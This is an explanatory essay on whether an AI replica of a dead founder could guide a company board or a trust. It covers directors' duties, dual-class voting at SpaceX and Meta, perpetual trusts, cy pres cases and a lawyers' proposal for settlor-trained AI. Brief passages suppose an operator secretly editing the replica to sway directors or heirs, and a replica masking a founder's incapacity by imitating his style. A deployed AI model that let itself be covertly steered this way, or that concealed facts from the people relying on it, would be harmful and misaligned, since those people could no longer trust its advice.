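Directors who follow a replica's instructions risk breaching their duties. Australian directors can't act "blindly at the direction of another person", in the words of a textbook that Bell quotes. British directors must exercise independent judgement, except where the company's constitution authorises them to act otherwise. If the constitution told directors to follow the replica on certain matters, they might satisfy that duty by doing so, but they would still have to act with reasonable care and in good faith for the company's benefit.

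Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on a suitable expert, but the Delaware Code describes that expert as a person, so directors would be safer relying on a human adviser who had checked the replica's work. A charter can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, which might include knowingly giving up making decisions.

Proving that a board had surrendered its judgement would be hard. If the directors followed the replica on 49 decisions out of 50, they might have deferred to it, or they might simply have agreed with the founder. A company could test this by having directors write down their views before seeing the replica's. If they often changed their minds afterwards and could give no reason except the replica's answer, their agreement would look much more like deference.

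Courts can also look past the official board to the people who really run a company. British law recognises a shadow director, a person on whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to act. Witney explains that this is hard to prove because it isn't enough that directors seek someone's advice. A de facto director does a director's job without a valid appointment. *Dangers of acting as a de facto or shadow director*, guidance from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, lists negotiating on the board's behalf and hiring senior managers as signs of this. De facto directors have the same duties and liabilities as appointed ones.

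A replica can't be a shadow director, Bell concluded, because it isn't a legal person. He asked whether the AI's supplier, the company using it, or both should be liable, and whether it matters that the company can configure the system. The answer probably depends on who, if anyone, is giving instructions through the software:

- A living founder who leaves the board but keeps directing it through a replica could well be a shadow director. The software would be a way of passing on instructions, much like email.
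- An operator who secretly edits the replica to favour a sale could also be one, if the directors regularly do what it recommends. They would be following the operator without knowing it.
- An aide who negotiates and hires on the replica's advice might be a de facto director.
- An outside supplier that updates its model for all its customers has probably given no directions to this particular board, even if the update changes the replica's answers.

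If the founder is dead and nobody has altered the replica, there may be no living person behind its instructions. The appointed directors would then be the obvious people to sue. Because they would carry the legal risk of the founder's strategy, they would have a good reason to stop following it when it looks dangerous.

The directors might have obeyed the living founder because he could dismiss them. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, although companies with staggered board terms can require one. The replica can't remove anyone, so after the founder's death the board's obedience would depend on who controlled his votes. That person could dismiss the directors either for ignoring the replica or for following it.

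## How long can a founder's voting control last?

A founder's voting control can last as long as the shares that carry it, unless the company's charter or the law ends it sooner. Some charters cancel a founder's extra votes within months of the founder's death, while SpaceX's lets them pass to relatives and trusts with no end date. Whoever receives those votes can keep choosing the board and can ask an AI replica of the founder for advice on whom to pick.

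### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

Dual-class shares give one class more votes per share than another. Founders usually keep the high-vote class and sell the other to the public. Suppose a founder holds a fraction e of the equity, all in shares with k votes each, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's share of the votes is

ke ÷ (ke + 1 − e)

If a founder owns a fraction e of the equity in shares with k votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder's votes are proportional to ke and everyone else's to 1 − e. The founder therefore has a majority if e is greater than 1 ÷ (k + 1). That threshold is about 9.1% of the equity with ten votes a share and just under 4.8% with twenty.

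Meta is close to this simple case. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 342 million ten-vote Class B shares and 2,196 million one-vote Class A shares as of April 2026. The Class B shares made up 13.5% of the equity, and the formula gives their holders, chiefly Mark Zuckerberg, 60.9% of the votes.

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 10% of companies going public in the United States had unequal voting rights in 2000 and about 35% did in 2025. The recent growth is mostly in technology companies led by their founders and backed by venture capital. These figures cover companies with unequal votes of any kind, so they don't measure how many founders hold votes that would last beyond their deaths.

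### Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket, satellite and AI company, went public in June 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, Elon Musk would have about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Its share counts imply that he would hold 46.4% of the equity. For that stake, the formula gives 89.6% of the votes. This is too high because, contrary to the formula's two assumptions, some of Musk's shares carry only one vote and other people also hold ten-vote shares.

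| Step in the calculation | Musk's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of Musk's shares carry ten votes and nobody else's do | 89.6% |
| Count his 849 million Class A shares at one vote each | 88.3% |
| Count other holders' 477 million Class B shares at ten votes each | 82.4% |

A more general formula accounts for both complications. Suppose a company has A shares with one vote each and B shares with k votes each, and the founder owns a of the first kind and b of the second. The founder's share of the votes is then (a + kb) ÷ (A + kB).

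Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned. He will earn a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest depend on market values and on data centres beyond Earth. Excluding the unearned shares, Musk had 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes before the sale of new shares to the public. Tully (2026) reported these figures in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*.

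The final percentages may differ a little. The prospectus expected 5.7 billion Class B shares to be outstanding, but the charter SpaceX signed on 15 June, the *Restated Certificate of Formation of Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, authorises only 5.3 billion. In September, Adams and Ferreira put Musk's share of the votes at more than 80%.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds about 92% of them, according to the prospectus. The managers of public pension funds in California and New York complained to him that he could lose these positions only by voting against himself, Tully reported.

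Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that this rule works independently of the ten votes per share. Under the rule, Musk can control the board with less than 9.1% of the equity, as long as he has more Class B shares than all the other holders combined. On the prospectus's figures, he could reduce his stake to about 3.7% of the company and still choose most of its directors.

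### What happens to the votes when a founder dies

A sunset is a rule that ends special voting rights on a set date or after an event such as the holder's death. SpaceX's charter has no sunset for death, incapacity or the passage of time. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and turn into one-vote shares when their holder transfers them, even if the transfer happens automatically by law. But they keep their ten votes if the holder leaves them to a spouse, former spouse, parent, sibling, descendant or suitable trust. The recipient can pass them on in the same way, so the ten votes could last for generations.

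The trustee of such a trust can be a relative, a professional trustee or someone either of them appoints. The trust can benefit the holder's family or serve "a charitable or noncharitable purpose" that the holder defined. The charter therefore seems to allow a trust whose purpose is to keep SpaceX working towards a city on Mars. Trust law would determine whether such a trust could last for generations.

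Musk has already put all the Class B shares he has earned into trusts of which he is trustee. If he died, the next trustee would presumably cast those votes. The prospectus warns that his death or disability could seriously disrupt SpaceX, which has no life insurance on him. But Bebchuk and Kastiel's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* points out that the prospectus doesn't identify who would take over his votes. Investors therefore can't judge the person who might one day control the company.

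Musk's successors would not inherit everything. The charter provides that "the Founder" shall be chairman and chief executive if he is willing, and defines the founder as Elon Musk, so neither an heir nor a replica could claim those jobs. Musk must also still work for SpaceX to earn the remaining 1.3 billion shares. If his death cancelled those shares, his trusts would have about 78% of the votes, still a large majority.

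If he left his Class B shares to someone who doesn't qualify under the charter, such as a friend, those shares would drop to one vote each. The remaining Class B holders, with less than 4% of the equity, would then elect most of the directors, so the public would not gain control of the board.

Incapacity could be harder to deal with than death, because people may disagree about whether it has happened. For example, people went to court over the mental capacity of the media owner Sumner Redstone. SpaceX's charter contains no test of incapacity, so the terms of Musk's trusts would probably determine when another trustee could take over. A replica might delay that moment, because fewer people would notice a founder's incapacity if the replica kept answering staff in the founder's usual style.

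Accounts differ on how long Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta can last, and some reports mention a three-year limit. Before going public in 2012, the company, then called Facebook, told investors that he might pass control to a successor of his choice. In 2016 it proposed terms that would have ended his control if he stopped leading the company, but it abandoned the plan the following year.

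The 2012 account best fits the charter in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2021). Class B shares lose their extra votes only if a holder makes a transfer that the charter doesn't permit, or if holders of a majority of the Class B votes choose to convert the whole class. The clause doesn't list the holder's death as a trigger or include a three-year period. Zuckerberg's successors would therefore keep ten votes a share if the charter permits the transfer to them, and would otherwise lose the extra votes immediately.

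The second situation also lets Zuckerberg create his own sunset. Class B holders can choose a future event that will convert their shares, such as his death. If he expected his heirs to obey a replica he didn't trust, he could have the shares convert when he dies to keep his heirs from using the replica to control Meta.

Other technology companies went public with firmer limits. At Snap, a founder's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares nine months after his death. Pinterest's terms let its board set the conversion date between 90 and 540 days after the death or permanent incapacity of its co-founder Ben Silbermann. At Lyft, the conversion was due nine months after the death or disability of the last of its two founders, and the independent directors could extend this to 18 months. Lyft's founders gave up their extra votes in 2025, when they left the board, so this provision was never used.

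These periods give a company time to find a new leader before control changes hands, but they also give the founder's successors time to use the votes.

### Should a founder's control expire?

Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that even investors who admire Musk should worry about control with no time limit. He may be the best person to run SpaceX at 54, but nobody can be sure that he will be at 74 or 84. They add that many business leaders were outstanding for a time and later destroyed value.

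Their second concern is that a founder has less incentive to protect the company's value as the founder sells shares. Suppose a founder with 4% of a company can arrange a deal that costs it $100 million but pays the founder $10 million personally. The founder loses $4 million on the shares and is still $6 million better off. With 40% of the company, the founder would lose $40 million on the shares and would have good reason to refuse the deal. If the founder keeps voting control with either stake, the other shareholders can't vote the deal down.

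In earlier work, the two professors proposed that dual-class structures should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. The legal scholar Bernard Sharfman replied that companies and investors should be free to negotiate their own terms. Investors know about the unequal votes when they buy, and can pay less for the shares or refuse them. Sharfman also argued that nobody can predict when a founder's control will start to do more harm than good, so a fixed date may remove a good leader too early.

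Adams and Ferreira give some support to sceptics of compulsory sunsets. They found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than other chief executives, and they consider the research inconclusive on whether dual-class structures lower a company's value. But a founder can step down as chief executive and keep the votes, so the finding about time in office doesn't show that voting control is short-lived.

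One theory is that unequal votes make it easier to replace a founder. In a company where every share has equal votes, a buyer may need half the shares to gain control. The founder knows more than the buyer about what the shares are worth and may hold out for too high a price. If the founder's votes are concentrated in 10% of the shares, the two have to agree on a price for far fewer shares.

This theory fits SpaceX and Meta poorly, because their Class B shares lose their extra votes when an outsider buys them. A buyer who bought all of Musk's 46% stake would get only about 35% of the votes and no vote on the directors whom Class B elects. Musk could still agree to a merger, but a buyer can't get his control just by buying a small block of his shares.

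Sharfman's argument about timing is strongest while the founder is alive and able to adapt. It is much weaker as a defence of votes that continue after death, because investors who paid for the founder's judgement then get somebody else's. Even a faithful replica would not fully solve this problem. Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about an 84-year-old leader applies even more to a replica that is never updated, and one that is updated would gradually give investors somebody else's judgement again.

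### A founder's death, step by step

Larch is an invented company with a billion shares. Its founder, Maya Lind, holds 150 million shares with ten votes each, and the other shares have one vote each. She owns 15% of the equity but has 63.8% of the votes. When she dies, her shares go into a trust with her daughter as trustee. She also leaves an AI replica that she trained on her decisions. Five things must happen for the replica to keep guiding Larch.

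| Step | What makes it happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust keeps the ten-vote shares | Law: the charter must permit it | A sunset or a forbidden transfer |
| The daughter asks the replica whom to elect, and agrees | Deference | She changes her mind |
| She elects the directors | Law: a person must cast valid votes | A sunset that leaves her without a majority |
| The directors follow the replica's strategy | Deference, and fear of dismissal | Their own judgement or legal duties |
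| Staff carry out the strategy | The board's authority over employees | A board that gives different orders |

By law, the daughter holds the votes and the directors hold the board's powers. The replica has no legal power, so if the daughter lost interest in it, the directors could immediately ignore it.

The mother could try to oblige her daughter to keep deferring to the replica. She could write this into the trust, which raises the question of whether a trustee may properly follow the replica's advice. Or she could have her daughter sign a contract with the company that runs the replica, promising to vote as the replica recommends.

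The contract could destroy the control it was meant to preserve. SpaceX's charter, for example, treats a binding agreement about control of a share's votes as a transfer. It makes exceptions for certain agreements with other Class B holders, directors or the company itself, but an agreement with an outside AI supplier would not normally qualify. If Larch had the same rule, the contract would probably turn the daughter's shares into one-vote shares. She could follow the replica voluntarily for 40 years without triggering the rule.

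Suppose that Larch's charter has a sunset nine months after the founder's death. The trust's 150 million shares then carry 15% of the votes. To elect a director against opposition, the daughter needs another 35%, or about 41% of the other shareholders' votes if everyone votes. The replica can still advise her, and other investors may find its arguments persuasive. But they can now outvote her, so she needs their support to replace directors who ignore the replica.

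A founder's influence can continue after a sunset takes effect. If Larch holds its annual meeting eight months after Lind's death, her daughter can still elect the whole board for a one-year term. Unless the other shareholders remove them early, those directors could follow the replica until 20 months after the death. They could also sign contracts or sell businesses, and a later board might be unable to reverse the sales. A sunset that took effect at Lind's death would prevent this, but it could leave Larch open to a takeover while it had no leader.

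Even without a sunset, a quarrel among heirs could end the family's voting control. Suppose Lind had left her shares equally to three children instead of putting them in trust. Each would have 21.3% of the votes. Any two would have 42.6%, so they could lose if the third sided with the public shareholders. Founders' families have always faced this danger, but a replica could reduce it. Children who would not accept one another's leadership might agree to follow what seems to be their mother's advice, and so keep voting together.

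That would extend Lind's control if the replica were faithful to her. It would also let its operator, even without owning any shares, influence all three children, and through them 63.8% of the votes, by changing the replica's instructions.

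## How does the law limit control by the dead, and why?

A founder who puts shares or money into a trust can keep directing them after death through the trust's terms, which lawyers call dead-hand control. For about three centuries, English and American courts limited most of this control to roughly a hundred years. Most US states have since removed or extended that limit, so the main restraint there is now a court's power to change terms that no longer work.

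### The rule against perpetuities

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the late seventeenth century to stop landowners from tying up estates forever. Under the rule, an interest in property is valid only if, when it is created, it is certain to vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive at the time. An interest vests once its holder is identifiable and has no further condition to meet. Courts usually follow Harvard professor John Chipman Gray's wording of the rule, as Sitkoff (2018) explains in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law*.

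Suppose a founder creates a trust in 2026 and sets its limit at 21 years after the death of her one-year-old grandson. If he lives to 90, he will die in 2115 and the limit will fall in 2136. The American railroad magnate Wellington Burt used the rule this way to keep his fortune from his family until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. His descendants waited 91 years, according to *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (Lam, 2019).

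The requirement of certainty made the rule notoriously harsh. The Ministry of Justice's explanatory notes, *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), compare two gifts in a will. A gift to the first of a man's children to reach 21 is valid, because any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of his death. A gift to the first of his children to become a doctor is void if none is a doctor yet, because one might qualify 30 years after he dies. It would fail even if his daughter were about to finish medical school. Parliament softened the rule in 1964 by letting families wait and see whether someone qualifies in time.

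The rule governs when interests vest, so it limits how long a trust lasts only indirectly. The founder in the example could give every descendant alive in 2136 an income for life, and their interests would vest just in time. A descendant born in 2135 who lived to 90 would still be drawing that income in 2225, under terms written 199 years earlier.

### Trusts that last for centuries

England and Wales now have a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts, which a settlor can't change. American states have gone much further. Sitkoff listed 33 states, plus the District of Columbia, that appeared to allow perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts in 2018. Minnesota adopted a 500-year period in August 2025, according to Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*. West Virginia extended its period from 90 years to 1,000 for trusts created after 1 July 2025 (LegiPlex, *West Virginia 2025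 Regular Session*, 2025). The state Senate passed the change 33 to 0 (West Virginia Senate, *Roll Call*, 2025).

The table shows how some of these limits apply to a trust created in 2026. The figures for Washington, Tennessee, Nevada and Wyoming come from Sitkoff's list.

| Law | Period | Limit for a 2026 trust |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional rule, with the one-year-old grandson | 110 years | 2136 |
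| England and Wales | 125 years | 2151 |
| Washington | 150 years | 2176 |
| Tennessee | 360 years | 2386 |
| Nevada | 365 years | 2391 |
| Minnesota | 500 years | 2526 |
| West Virginia, Wyoming | 1,000 years | 3026 |
| South Dakota | No limit | None |

The main cause was the federal tax on transfers that skip a generation, according to *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003). Property within that tax's exemption can stay in a trust for generations without being subject to estate tax at each death. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan) puts the exemption at just under $26 million for a married couple in 2023, and the estate tax at 40%. Ignoring any growth, $26 million would shrink to about $5.6 million if a family paid the full tax at three successive deaths, but would remain intact in a perpetual trust.

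States competed for this trust business. South Dakota managed more than $367 billion in trust assets by the end of 2020, according to a figure Cronan cites. Legislators wanted the business and families wanted lower taxes, so longer control by the dead was largely a by-product. But a founder could still use a trust that never has to end to hold high-vote shares, if the company's charter doesn't remove their extra votes when the founder dies.

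### What a trust may be for

The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000 that states can adopt and alter, requires a trust's purposes to be lawful, achievable and consistent with public policy. The official comments, which the Kansas Judicial Council reproduces, list purposes that break this rule, such as encouraging crime or divorce, interfering with the freedom to marry, and limiting religious freedom. They also rule out frivolous purposes.

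Settlors can still impose many conditions within these limits. Lam cites a 2009 Illinois case to show that people can make an inheritance depend on their grandchildren marrying within a particular faith. The grandchildren remain free to marry anyone, but they could lose the inheritance if they marry outside the faith.

A private trust normally needs beneficiaries, partly so that somebody can sue a trustee who ignores its terms. A charitable trust doesn't need them because the state's attorney general can enforce it. It can also last forever. The code also permits trusts for the care of animals and for other non-charitable purposes, such as tending a grave. Someone named in the terms or appointed by a court can enforce these. For all of these except animal-care trusts, the model text ends enforcement after 21 years, though each state may choose a different period.

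This distinction matters to a founder who wants a trust to serve a mission instead of a family. For example, a founder might set up a trust to keep a rocket company working towards a city on Mars. If a court considered the mission beneficial to the community, the trust might count as charitable and could continue indefinitely. If the court considered the mission an ordinary commercial aim, the 21-year limit would apply in a state that kept the model text. The court could also decide that the trust held more property than it needed, and the surplus would normally go to the founder's heirs.

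### Changing a private trust

The beneficiaries of an English trust can jointly override the settlor's intentions. Because of *Claflin v. Claflin*, an 1889 Massachusetts case, American beneficiaries can't end or change a trust in a way that would defeat one of the settlor's material purposes, even if they all agree.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a living settlor and all the beneficiaries can together set aside even a material purpose of the trust. After the settlor dies, nobody can give the settlor's consent, so the settlor's wishes can become harder to change. The code's model text does not presume that a clause protecting a beneficiary's share from creditors is a material purpose. The committee that adapted the code for Kansas deleted the word "not", which reversed the presumption and made trusts with such clauses harder to end.

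Courts can also change a trust's terms when something the settlor didn't foresee would defeat or seriously impair its purposes. In more than half the states, a trustee with discretion over payments can "decant" the trust by moving its property into a new trust with updated terms. Sitkoff notes that decanting is less clearly tied to what the settlor wanted. A settlor can prohibit decanting in the trust's terms, but one who doesn't think to may leave the trustee with considerable power over the trust's future.

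### Redirecting charitable gifts

A charitable trust can outlive its purpose, as when a fund for curing a disease continues after doctors have eliminated it. Courts deal with this through a doctrine called cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Traditionally, as *Beyond Donor Intent* explains, someone who wanted a change had to prove that:

- the original purpose had become impossible or impracticable
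- the purpose was really charitable
- the donor had a general charitable intent, and so would have preferred a revised trust to none

The Uniform Trust Code makes it easier for courts to redirect charitable trusts. Under the version in the Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2023*, a court can do so when a trust's purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The trust doesn't fail, and its property doesn't go back to the donor's heirs. Lopez's *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* describes the code as turning one of the traditional requirements into a presumption.

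The code's 21-year period for charitable trusts applies only to an express term that would send the property to a non-charitable recipient, such as a relative. Such a term overrides the court's power if it takes effect within 21 years of the trust's creation, or if the property returns to a donor who is still alive. The *Maine Revised Statutes* allow 50 years instead of 21. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Adam Hirsch described the period more broadly than the text does, writing that the code presumes general charitable intent, rebuttably for 21 years and conclusively after that.

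Suppose a donor leaves money to maintain a lighthouse and directs that the money go to her nephew if the lighthouse closes. The nephew gets the money if it closes after 15 years, but if it closes after 30, a court can give the money to another charitable purpose, such as a lifeboat service. If she had written nothing about her nephew, he would have no claim under the code at either date, even if she had told friends that she wanted him to have the money.

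### Beryl Buck's money and Joseph Pulitzer's newspaper

Beryl Buck was a widow in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. When she died in 1975, she left most of her estate for "providing care for the needy in Marin County, California" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The estate was mainly shares in a small oil company, worth about $11.7 million for tax purposes. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $253 million (Dale 1987, *The Buck Trust*).

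The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served five counties but was sending most of its grants to the wealthiest, Marin. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend some of the income in the other four. It argued that the restriction had become impracticable and inefficient, and that Buck would not have limited so large a gift to Marin. It did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs.

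Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, who had lived next door to her for decades, insisted she would have. All five of her wills, the first from 1961, had kept the money in Marin, and Cook said she had expected the shares to become much more valuable. The judge refused to hear evidence about needs in the other counties. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned. The judge still had to rule because some parties hadn't settled. In August 1986 he held that cy pres did not apply, finding that Buck had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". The trust paid the legal fees, which came to more than $12 million.

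The foundation might have a better argument now that many states allow redirection when a purpose becomes wasteful. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* suggests that an endowment might be wasteful if it has grown to produce far more income than its purpose needs. But the foundation's own director had written in 1983 that Marin had more worthwhile requests than the trust could pay for, so the money was still doing some good there, even though it could do more elsewhere.

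The court that dealt with Joseph Pulitzer's will was much more willing to intervene. Pulitzer, who died in 1911, left his controlling shares in the publisher of *The World*, a New York newspaper, in trust, with his three sons as trustees. He barred them from selling the shares "under any circumstances whatever". He gave his sons and descendants the duty of "preserving, perfecting and perpetuating" the paper, which he said he had run "from motives higher than mere gain".

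By 1931 the company's three newspapers were failing. They had lost an average of about $812,000 a year since 1926 and almost $2 million in 1930, and their reserves would last only about three months. The sons asked for permission to sell (*In re the Estate of Pulitzer*). Judge Foley gave them general authority to sell but said he had no power to approve the deal they had negotiated. He held that Pulitzer's dominant purpose must have been to give his children a fair income and preserve the property for his grandchildren. Foley reasoned that a man of Pulitzer's business sense could not have wanted the papers to continue out of "mere vanity" until they destroyed the whole asset. A higher court later affirmed the decision.

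Foley's account of Pulitzer's purpose is hard to reconcile with what Pulitzer wrote. A man who ran a newspaper from motives higher than gain might have preferred to spend the last of its money on journalism. But the trust paid income to his family, and obeying the ban on selling would not have kept *The World* in business for long. Foley also had a close precedent, because in 1893 a court had let executors sell *The New York Times* despite a similar ban in an owner's will.

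Both judges said they were following the donor's intentions. The cases differ in whether the donor's terms could still work. Marin's charities could go on spending Buck's money, while *The World* was about to run out of money. For a founder who wants instructions to survive in court, whether anyone will still be able to carry them out therefore matters more than whether a later generation will think them unwise.

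### Should the wishes of the dead count?

Supporters of dead-hand control usually begin with the donor's freedom. American law treats the right to decide who gets one's property at death, and on what conditions, as part of owning it. This freedom may also encourage people to work and save. Donors also know their families. A mother who knows that one son gambles, for example, can have a trustee pay him a monthly income that he can't sell and his creditors can't seize. In an 1875 case that Sitkoff quotes, a US Supreme Court justice saw no good reason to stop a parent from protecting a child this way.

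These arguments get weaker with time. The mother knows her son, but she knows nothing about a descendant born in 2300, and she would probably not work much harder today for the power to control that person's income. It is also unclear how much donors would mind if courts changed their terms more freely. Dale knew of no data on whether such changes discourage giving, and suggested looking at Britain, which greatly widened cy pres in 1960.

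Lam makes the philosophical case against enforcing dead people's wishes by comparing wealth with votes. If citizens could write a vote into their wills that officials had to count in every future election, most people would object, because the dead don't have to live with the result and can't learn what has changed. Lam argues that the same objections apply to wealth, and that enforcing the wishes of the dead takes power from the people who have to live with the consequences.

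The dead can't bargain either. Paul Smith's College in New York began with a bequest from Phelps Smith, who required the college to bear his father's name. When the college was in financial trouble, Joan Weill offered it $20 million if it would add her name to its own. A court upheld Smith's condition. If Smith had been alive, he could have weighed the tribute to his father against the college's survival and perhaps accepted the offer.

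Perpetual trusts may also entrench inequality. They can protect heirs from taxes and creditors for generations, and Lam fears an economy that reflects the preferences of a past aristocracy. Around 1800, when Peter Thellusson's will directed trustees to let the income on his fortune build up for decades, some English politicians feared that such fortunes could threaten the power of the Crown. But lawsuits and poor returns can consume even a very large trust, and Thellusson's ended after 63 years worth only slightly more than at the start, according to Hirsch. A modern trust with tax advantages and professional managers might do better.

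Philosophers such as Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher reply that people can suffer harm after they die. On this view, a person can have an interest in what happens in the world, not only in what they experience. If a man's friends secretly betray him, they wrong him even if he never finds out. If they can wrong him without his knowledge, perhaps they can also wrong him after his death, for example by breaking a promise they made to him.

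The reply is a good answer to the claim that the dead have no interests. It is a much weaker defence of perpetual trusts, because it doesn't show that a dead person's interest should outweigh those of everyone now alive. Lam thinks the interests of the living can fully explain whatever people feel they owe the dead. That view could still justify enforcing recent wills, since living people may take comfort in knowing that others will respect their own, but it gives little reason to obey somebody who died 500 years ago.

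Lam also finds it odd that the law enforces a dead person's wishes about wealth but not about business. For example, a founder can't legally require her company to keep manufacturing in her home town after she dies. The contrast is less sharp than Lam suggests. Pulitzer's sons kept *The World* for 20 years under his ban on selling it, and a trust with most of a company's votes can choose directors who share the founder's views about where to manufacture.

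### Precise terms and vague terms

A precise instruction is easy to enforce but soon goes out of date. Pulitzer's ban on selling *The World* lasted only 20 years. A vague instruction can last much longer because people can adapt it, but that also lets them decide what it means. If Pulitzer had merely asked his trustees to serve good journalism, they could have sold the paper at any time and argued that a richer owner would serve journalism better, and it would have been hard to prove them wrong.

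Buck's will combined the two. It specified the place precisely but allowed almost any charitable purpose, so the grants could change with the county's needs. This also gave the San Francisco Foundation wide discretion over grants within Marin. The foundation could even change the restriction to Marin without going to court if its distribution committee agreed unanimously. The committee voted four to two, with one abstention, so it couldn't use this power. Cook testified that he would not have recommended the foundation if he had known about the power.

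Hirsch, discussing an essay by the legal historian Lawrence Friedman, argues that perpetual trusts and looser rules on changing them developed together because the living would not put up with centuries of outdated restrictions. He concludes that, in the long run, charitable trusts preserve their founders' names but not their visions.

A trust can therefore keep property together for 1,000 years, but its founder's control won't last that long, because judges and trustees gradually replace the founder's judgement with their own. A founder could leave broad terms and appoint an old friend to interpret them, but the friend will die too. A settlor-trained AI, a replica of the founder meant to guide the trust's decisions, is an attempt to combine broad terms with answers that still come from the founder.

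## Could a trust be made to follow a replica of its dead founder?

In some American states, a trust could probably follow a replica of its dead founder if a person or company held the legal powers and did what the replica recommended. English trustees can consult a replica, but they have to make the decisions themselves. No court appears to have ruled on such an arrangement.

### Murphy and Hirsch's proposal

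Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the American law firm McGuireWoods, proposed the settlor-trained AI in *Trusts & Estates* magazine in May 2025. Murphy (2025) explained how it would work in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever*. A settlor supplies her emails, texts, social media posts and journals, and answers questions about imaginary situations. An AI trained on this material learns to decide as she would. After her death, whoever runs the trust asks the AI what to do.

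The founder's answers to hypothetical questions would probably help most. Few people's emails show whether they would rather pay for a granddaughter's business or a grandson's medical treatment, but a lawyer can ask the founder directly.

The AI can't be the trustee. Most states accept only individuals and certain organisations, such as banks and trust companies, as trustees. Software isn't a legal person, so beneficiaries couldn't sue it for wasting their money. Murphy and Hirsch suggest making an LLC the trustee, in states that allow it, with an operating agreement that requires the LLC's human manager to follow the AI.

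Murphy also describes the manager as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to obey it. Suppose the AI recommends investing $2 million in a company that went bankrupt that morning. The manager should refuse, so the agreement has to specify when the manager may refuse. The AI makes nearly all the decisions if the manager can reject only obvious errors, but it is only an adviser if the manager can reject anything that seems unwise.

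The proposal covers a range of arrangements, from a human trustee who asks the AI for advice to an AI that makes most decisions with very little oversight. The AI could also act as a trust director, who instructs the trustee on particular matters, or as a protector. The law firm Day Pitney, for example, describes a distribution adviser who tells a trustee which charities to pay and how much. A protector usually supervises the trustee and may be able to replace it. A founder unsure whether software could hold either position could appoint a person and ask them to consult the AI.

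| Arrangement | What happens if the AI and the human disagree |
|---|---|
| Human trustee with the AI as adviser | The trustee decides |
| AI shares decisions with human co-trustees | The trust's terms have to say whose view prevails |
| Human trust director who consults the AI | The director decides and instructs the trustee |
| LLC trustee whose manager must follow the AI | The AI's answer prevails, unless the agreement lets the manager refuse |

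### Letters of wishes

Settlors already guide their trustees through letters of wishes. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (High Court of Justice, 2008), Mr Justice Briggs described such a letter as a way to make non-binding requests about how trustees use their discretion. The letter lets trustees respond to events the settlor didn't foresee. It also lets the settlor tell them, for example, that one son drinks too much, without putting this in a document that the whole family has a right to read.

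Murphy compares a settlor-trained AI to a "living letter of wishes". In an ordinary letter, a settlor might ask trustees to pay for the grandchildren's education without saying whether that includes a year at a flying school. In *On Living and Undead Wills*, Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja (2020) point out that readers of a letter can't ask its dead author to clear up an ambiguity, and the author can't adjust the message to new circumstances. A replica could answer questions about the flying school and about kinds of education that don't exist yet.

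The law on letters of wishes doesn't fit a replica well. According to *Letters of Wishes* (Kamin and Brown, 2026), only New Hampshire and Delaware have statutes on these letters. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* define one as a "writing created by a trustor" (settlor). Text that software generates ten years after the settlor's death probably doesn't qualify.

A replica may also reflect the settlor's intentions from the wrong time. Under the Delaware Code's *Trustee's exercise of discretion; review by court; discretionary interests* (2025), she can write the letter at any time, but it must reflect what she intended when she signed the trust. The letter can apply that intention to facts she didn't anticipate, which is what a replica is meant to do. But if she signed the trust in 2026 and kept training the replica until 2046, the replica would reflect her later opinions. A copy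 frozen in 2026 would fit the statute better but be 20 years more out of date. English law is unsettled too, because Briggs left open whether letters written well after the trust have the same status.

Under the Delaware statute, a trustee does not abuse her discretion by considering a qualifying letter when a trust's terms are ambiguous. A trustee who relies on a replica may not have this protection. A cautious settlor could write down her answers to a few hundred imaginary cases, refer to the trust in the document and give the trustee a copy. The trustee could then rely on the settlor's own words and use the replica mainly to find the relevant passages.

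A replica may also be harder to keep private than a letter of wishes. Delaware trustees generally don't have to show one to beneficiaries. But a replica may draw on decades of messages, which Murphy warns could become part of the record in a dispute. The founder's children might then learn what she had said about each of them.

### How good is a replica's answer as evidence?

Burkhard Schafer, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, suggested in *ZombAIs* (2010) that a judge interpreting a will could consult software trained on the dead person's values. Schafer imagined a man who leaves his property to "my grandchildren" without knowing that his son has a secret child. A judge then has to decide whether he meant to include that child. People would train the software by answering questions and correcting its mistakes, and they would decide for themselves when it was good enough to represent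 them.

In theory, Schafer argued, the software would succeed if it predicted the man's answer better than a judge who had never met him and had only the will to go on. A court might also require the software to be more likely right than wrong, and could check this using its record during training.

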